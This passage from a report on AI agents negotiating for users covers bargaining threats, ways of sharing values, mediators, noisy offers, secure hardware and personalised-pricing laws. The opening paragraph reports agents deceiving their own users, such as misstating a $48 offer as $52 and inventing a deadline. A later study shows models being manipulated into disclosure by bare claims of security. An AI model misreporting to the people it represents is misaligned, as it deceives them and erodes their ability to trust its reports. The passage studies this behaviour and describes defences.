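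Ordinary errors would make disloyalty even harder to detect. Pan and colleagues gave agents no reason to betray their users, yet found misconduct towards those users in 14.3 percent of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A user who discovered such a falsehood couldn't easily tell whether it was a mistake or served the provider's interests. The final deal may not help the user tell, either. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* concludes that reaching an agreement doesn't prove that an agent represented its user faithfully.

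There is therefore fairly good evidence that people miss this kind of betrayal, at least in experiments. The claim that providers will take advantage of this is a forecast based on their incentives.

### Threats

Hard bargaining can take away everything the buyer would gain from a deal, but no more, because the buyer can walk away. A threat removes that protection. In 1953 Nash extended the bargaining solution to cases in which each side can first commit to a threat that it must carry out if they don't agree. Suppose only the seller can make one. If *T* is the total gain from the deal, *h* the harm that the threat would do to the buyer and *c* what it would cost the seller to carry out, then

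seller's gain = (*T* + *h* − *c*)/2

buyer's gain = (*T* − *h* + *c*)/2

In the rice sale, *T* is $1. A threat that would cost the buyer 60 cents and the seller 10 cents raises the price from $1.50 to $1.75. If the threat would cost the buyer $3 instead, the price rises to $2.95. The rice is worth $2 to the buyer, who loses 95 cents and would have been better off never meeting the seller.

The seller's best threat is the one with the largest difference between *h* and *c*, so the seller needs to know what the buyer most fears losing. For a small business, that could be its good reputation or one important customer. A price limit doesn't contain this information, but a fuller value model might. Access to such a model is therefore more dangerous than access to a limit, even though both could come from the same leaked instructions.

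Such threats are predicted to cause harm, but the price-bargaining experiments described earlier could not test this, because the worst an agent could do to its counterpart was refuse a deal. Nash's calculation also assumes that the seller would carry out the threat, although doing so costs 10 cents and brings in nothing once the talks have failed. A human seller would often back down. Threats from a program whose code the buyer can inspect might be more believable, for the same reason that its promises would be.

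## Ways to share information without being exploited

Two parties who tell each other nothing are hard to exploit, but they are likely to miss good deals. Each therefore wants to reveal enough information to find a good deal without letting the other take their share of it.

### Rankings instead of exact values

A simple precaution is for an agent to reveal how it ranks its priorities but keep its exact values private. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 90 markets of their goods-swapping game, each with two goods. One agent held two to six units of one good and a single unit of the other, and its counterpart held the reverse. Each preferred the good it had less of. The agents had eight messages to agree on a swap.

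One of these markets, with the goods renamed as apples and pears, shows why a ranking can be enough.

| Agent | Holds | Value of an apple | Value of a pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 apples, 1 pear | 45 | 55 |
| B | 1 apple, 3 pears | 95 | 5 |

The total gain is largest when A swaps three apples for three pears, which gives A a gain of 30 and B a gain of 270. The agents can find this swap from their rankings alone, because each gives up units it values less for the same number of units it values more. If A knows B's exact values, it also knows that B would accept one apple for three pears. With that trade, A's gain rises to 120 and B's falls to 80, so the total drops from 300 to 200. If A knew only B's ranking, it couldn't be sure B would accept, because B would refuse if it valued apples at 55 and pears at 45.

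The effect of exact values depended on the model. The table shows the average share of the maximum total gain that pairs of the same model achieved.

| Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 achieved nearly all the available gain with rankings, so exact values could add little. Claude Sonnet 5 had much more room to improve, and with exact values it proposed better swaps and both sides gained. The difference persisted when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models. Exact values raised the total gain for Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the type of market, but lowered it by about 10 points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in markets where one side had more opportunity to profit at the other's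 expense.

Rankings became less useful as the number of goods grew. With two goods, the agents could reach the maximum by each handing over everything it held in abundance. With ten goods, that swap achieved only 43 to 72 percent of the maximum, because some transfers moved a good to the side that valued it less. An agent can't identify those transfers from a ranking, since knowing that a counterpart ranks pears fourth doesn't tell it which of them values pears more. Exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, which went from 63.8 to 80.4 percent, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. These results come from only six basic markets, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

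Agents can also start with little information and learn more by talking. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased the total gain of GPT-5.1 agents by 30.6 percentage points when they knew nothing about each other's values, but by only 2.8 points when they knew the exact values.

In the sealed-price auctions described earlier, sharing rankings usually worked better than sharing exact values. Exact values lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models, mainly because buyers and sellers demanded too much. The prices still matched suitable buyers with suitable sellers, and if all the worthwhile pairs among these had traded, the total gain would have exceeded 99 percent of the maximum for every model. All six pairings of different models also did worse with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

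In a smaller auction test with four models, everyone saw rankings, but only one side also saw exact values. The sellers' share of the gain fell when only the buyers had the exact values and rose when only the sellers had them. An agent in such an auction therefore has good reason to keep its exact limit private, even if it reveals its rank.

Rankings offer less protection outside the laboratory, where nobody guarantees that they are true. A car buyer who doesn't care about colour can claim that it is critical, then appear to make a large concession by giving it up. Even an honest ranking can be used against the party that reveals it, as in the earlier example of the customer who preferred early delivery. When price is the only term, there are no priorities to rank. The closest equivalent is to reveal only that a profitable price exists, which had mixed effects in the bargaining experiments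 described earlier.

### A mediator that sees both sides

The parties could instead give their exact values to a neutral mediator. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in 30 of the two-good markets. They told a third copy of the same model to maximise the agents' total gain and propose a trade, which took effect only if both agents privately accepted it. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with rankings. When neither the mediator nor the agents had exact values, direct negotiation beat mediation. Erdogan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the agents could learn from each other as they talked.

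This doesn't prove that moving the information to a mediator helps. As Erdogan and colleagues point out, the mediator also had a different goal, different instructions and a different way of communicating. Two agents told to maximise their joint gain might have done equally well with exact values and no mediator.

The mediator's goal also affects how much each party gains. In the market with apples and pears, a mediator that maximises the total proposes three apples for three pears, and B gets nine times as much as A. A mediator that follows the Nash bargaining solution proposes two apples for three pears. A then gains 75 and B gains 175, and the total falls from 300 to 250. The parties therefore have to agree on a goal before they hand over their values, but each may already suspect which goal would favour it.

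The experimenters also gave the mediator true values, while real parties can lie. Suppose A tells the total-maximising mediator that an apple is worth 90 to it, when the true value is 45. Three pears are worth 165 to A, so the mediator concludes that A would give at most one apple for them. It proposes that trade, and A gains 120 instead of 30. A gets the same hard bargain as before without seeing B's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to mediators too, so better instructions can't fully solve this problem in price bargaining when neither side can be sure that a deal is possible.

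### Randomised offers

A party that never states its limit may still reveal it through its offers, as Alice's agent did when negotiating her health insurance. Rani tested a defence that adds random noise to such offers. The agent first calculates an offer from its budget:

planned offer = first offer + (budget − first offer) × (*t*/*T*)^α

Here *t* is the current round, *T* is the last round, and α sets how fast the agent concedes. The agent then adds a random amount with an average of zero and a typical size of

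σ = σmax × (1 − *t*/*T*)^β

The noise is largest at the start and shrinks as the deadline approaches, at a rate set by β. If the noise pushes an offer above the budget, the agent offers the budget instead.

The table shows how often Rani's three prediction programs still estimated the budget to within about $300 as the noise grew, and how the negotiations changed.

| Maximum noise (σmax) | Correct estimates | Agreements | Final price as a share of budget |
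|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 97.0% | 0.890 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 93.2% | 0.889 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 91.2% | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 91.8% | 0.908 |
| 0.50 | 30% | 90.5% | 0.932 |
| 1.00 | 27% | 90.5% | 0.954 |

Rani recommends a maximum of 0.25. In the main test at that setting, 9.6 percent of negotiations ended without agreement, up from 3.0 percent, and negotiations took 1.43 times as long.

Adding noise raises the final price, which Rani counts as a slight improvement even though the buyer pays more. With a budget of $3,000, Alice would pay about $2,670 without noise, $2,724 at the recommended noise setting and $2,862 at the highest. Privacy is worth the extra money to her only if an insurer that guessed her budget would charge her even more. The experiment can't show whether it would, because the programs only analyzed the offers and didn't bargain.

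The method also has a formal guarantee, based on an idea called differential privacy. Take two budgets that differ by no more than a chosen amount, and let *S* be any set of possible offer sequences. The guarantee is that

P(*S* with one budget) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*S* with the other budget) + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, the offers are almost equally likely under either budget, so they reveal little about it. But Rani's formula gives an ε of 20 for the last round alone, which allows offers to be about 485 million times as likely under one budget as under the other. The evidence of protection therefore comes from the programs' lower success rate rather than the guarantee.

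That evidence has limits too. Rani trained the three programs on offers without noise and tested them on noisy ones, which makes the defence look stronger. But a fourth program that adapted to the noise did only slightly better, at 34.1 percent compared with 32.5 percent for a similar program that didn't. None of the programs could probe, for example by refusing $2,900 to see whether Alice's agent would go higher.

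Capping offers at the true budget gives the insurer another clue to it. If noise pushes several offers above $3,000 and the agent cuts each of them to exactly $3,000, the insurer can guess that this is the budget. Rani suggests capping offers at a public figure above the budget, and the formal proof assumes such a cap, but the agent might then offer more than Alice can pay. A simpler defence is to make each offer $50 higher than the last, whatever the budget is. Until the agent stops, the insurer learns only that the budget is at least as high as the latest offer, but an agent with a large budget may take many rounds to reach a price the insurer will accept.

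### Secure hardware

The two agents could also tell each other everything in a place where nobody else can learn what they said. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the sale of an invention. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but can then use it without paying. The inventor may keep it secret for this reason, so both lose a worthwhile deal.

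Stephenson and colleagues propose running both sides' agents in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading what is inside. The process has four steps:

1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over the price.
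3. If both accept, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the system deletes the invention and the whole conversation.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the inventor keeps the invention secret, the inventor has $400,000 and the investor gains nothing. Inside the secure system, the Nash bargaining solution gives a price of $700,000, so each side is $300,000 better off than without a deal.

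Real hardware can fail, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, *k* of which would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, and each colluder loses *C* when the theft comes to light, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at one half and *C* at $1 million, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. If three providers would have to collude to steal it, the limit rises to $21 million, because they would split the proceeds and escape detection only one time in eight. If the invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

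Agents can also make mistakes. The investor's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' calculations, the budget cap lets the investor tolerate 50 percent larger errors before the arrangement stops being worthwhile. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test real agents.

A price limit is also harder to share this way than an invention. An investor's agent can test whether an invention works, but a buyer's agent can't check a seller's claim to need at least $1.40 for a bag of rice. Secure hardware can keep the claim secret but can't ensure that it's true. The programs of DiGiovanni and Clifton described earlier avoid this problem only by assuming that whatever a party reveals is true. The agreed price can also reveal the limit. If the agents always split the surplus equally, a buyer with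 a limit of $2 who pays $1.50 can work out that the seller's limit was $1. This may not matter in a single sale, but it does if the two expect to bargain again.

### Can an agent tell that it is safe?

A language model in a secure environment can't observe the hardware directly, so it has to rely on text describing the environment, including the result of any security check. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about one of ten inventions. Another model scored how much the answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

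| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.30 |
| It is secure, without proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but a check fails | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models reveal less. But an unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest counterpart might exploit the models by making such a claim. A successful check added little on average, because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park simulated the security checks and scored only one reply per run, so the models might behave differently in a real negotiation.

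Agents can also fail to benefit from a secure environment because they distrust it. Bottazzi and Park report that in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate under these protections formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents without them. A user could check the hardware before sending in an agent, and give the agent fixed instructions about what to reveal. The agent would then not have to judge whether the environment was secure, though language models don't always follow instructions.

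*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which the two sides' language models talk with full information but report only part of it to the people they represent.

### Sealed settlement offers

Two parties who disagree only about a price can negotiate without agents that share everything. Suppose a customer is suing a firm. The customer privately enters the lowest settlement they would accept, $40,000, and the firm enters the most it would pay, $50,000. A computer compares the two figures and settles the case at $45,000. If the firm had entered $30,000, the computer would report only that there was no deal.

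This is the midpoint procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, except that failed offers stay hidden. The customer can therefore enter a realistic figure without giving the firm a number to use against them in later talks. If failed offers were visible, they could also reveal a possible deal and tempt the two sides to keep talking.

Each side still has a reason to exaggerate, as in the original procedure, and repeated attempts make the system easier to exploit. A firm with unlimited attempts can start at $20,000 and raise its offer by $100 each time. If the customer's figure stays at $40,000, the firm will settle at almost exactly that price. To prevent this, the rules must limit the number of attempts, or the customer must change its figure between them.

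### Laws on personalised prices

A shopper who faces a posted price can't insist on a mediator or secure hardware, and may not know that the seller has estimated the most they would pay. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act addresses this lack of knowledge. It requires a business that uses an individual's personal data to set a price to display this notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025) reports that the law took effect on November 10, 2025, after a free-speech challenge had delayed enforcement.

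The law exempts ride fares based only on a trip's distance and duration, many insurers and financial institutions, and some discounts for existing subscribers, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026), a business first gets a warning and time to correct the problem, then faces penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. Proskauer reports that in January 2026 the attorney general wrote to the delivery company Instacart, questioning whether its notices were clear enough.

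A notice helps shoppers who can go elsewhere, because they learn that the seller may know the most they would pay. But it doesn't reveal whether the data raised or lowered the price. A customer who gets a $10 discount sees the same notice as one who pays $10 extra, so shoppers may learn to ignore it. Connecticut requires a notice only when personal data increased the price, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* explains. That notice is more informative, but the rule depends on what counts as the normal price. A shop might avoid the notice by setting a high list price and using personal data to decide who gets a discount.

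Several states and cities went further in 2026 and prohibited some personalised prices. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* shows that the state laws differ mainly in which sellers they cover. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes the newer measures in Seattle and New York.

| Place | What the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
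| Maryland | Certain food retailers and delivery services | In effect since October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers of goods and delivery services | Signed on June 4, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and other food | Signed on July 23, 2026 |
| Seattle | Personalised prices, much like New York City's ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York State | Online and store prices, with some exceptions | Passed in June 2026, still unsigned in mid-November |
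| New York City | Online and store prices | Passed by the city council on November 12, 2026 |

New York City's council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. If that is true, the app was using battery level to estimate how badly a customer needed the ride. The claim concerns one company, and Smalley notes that public evidence of such pricing is limited.

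Many of these measures allow discounts. New York City's bill exempts "bona fide" discounts and rewards, including loyalty programmes. Connecticut also protects loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as students and veterans, while Maryland's lawmakers removed a similar exemption, according to the trade group ICSC. Such exemptions let sellers charge less to people who can't afford the standard price, but a seller may be able to evade the ban by setting a high list price and offering discounts from it. New York City tries to prevent this by requiring exempt discounts to be legitimate and transparent.

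A ban can also raise prices for some buyers. In Dubé and Misra's model, most of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid more under its best single price than under personalised prices. A ceiling on personalised prices would have prevented most of the harm to customers while keeping the lower prices. None of the three state bans in force or signed into law would cover this case, because ZipRecruiter sold a service to businesses, not food or other goods to consumers.

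It is also unclear how these laws apply to negotiation between agents. Connecticut's ban covers personal data collected through technologies such as device tracking, location tools and biometric monitoring. If a buyer's agent carelessly reveals a $2,000 budget in conversation and the seller's agent raises its next offer, the seller has used personal information to charge more, but did not collect it through any such technology.
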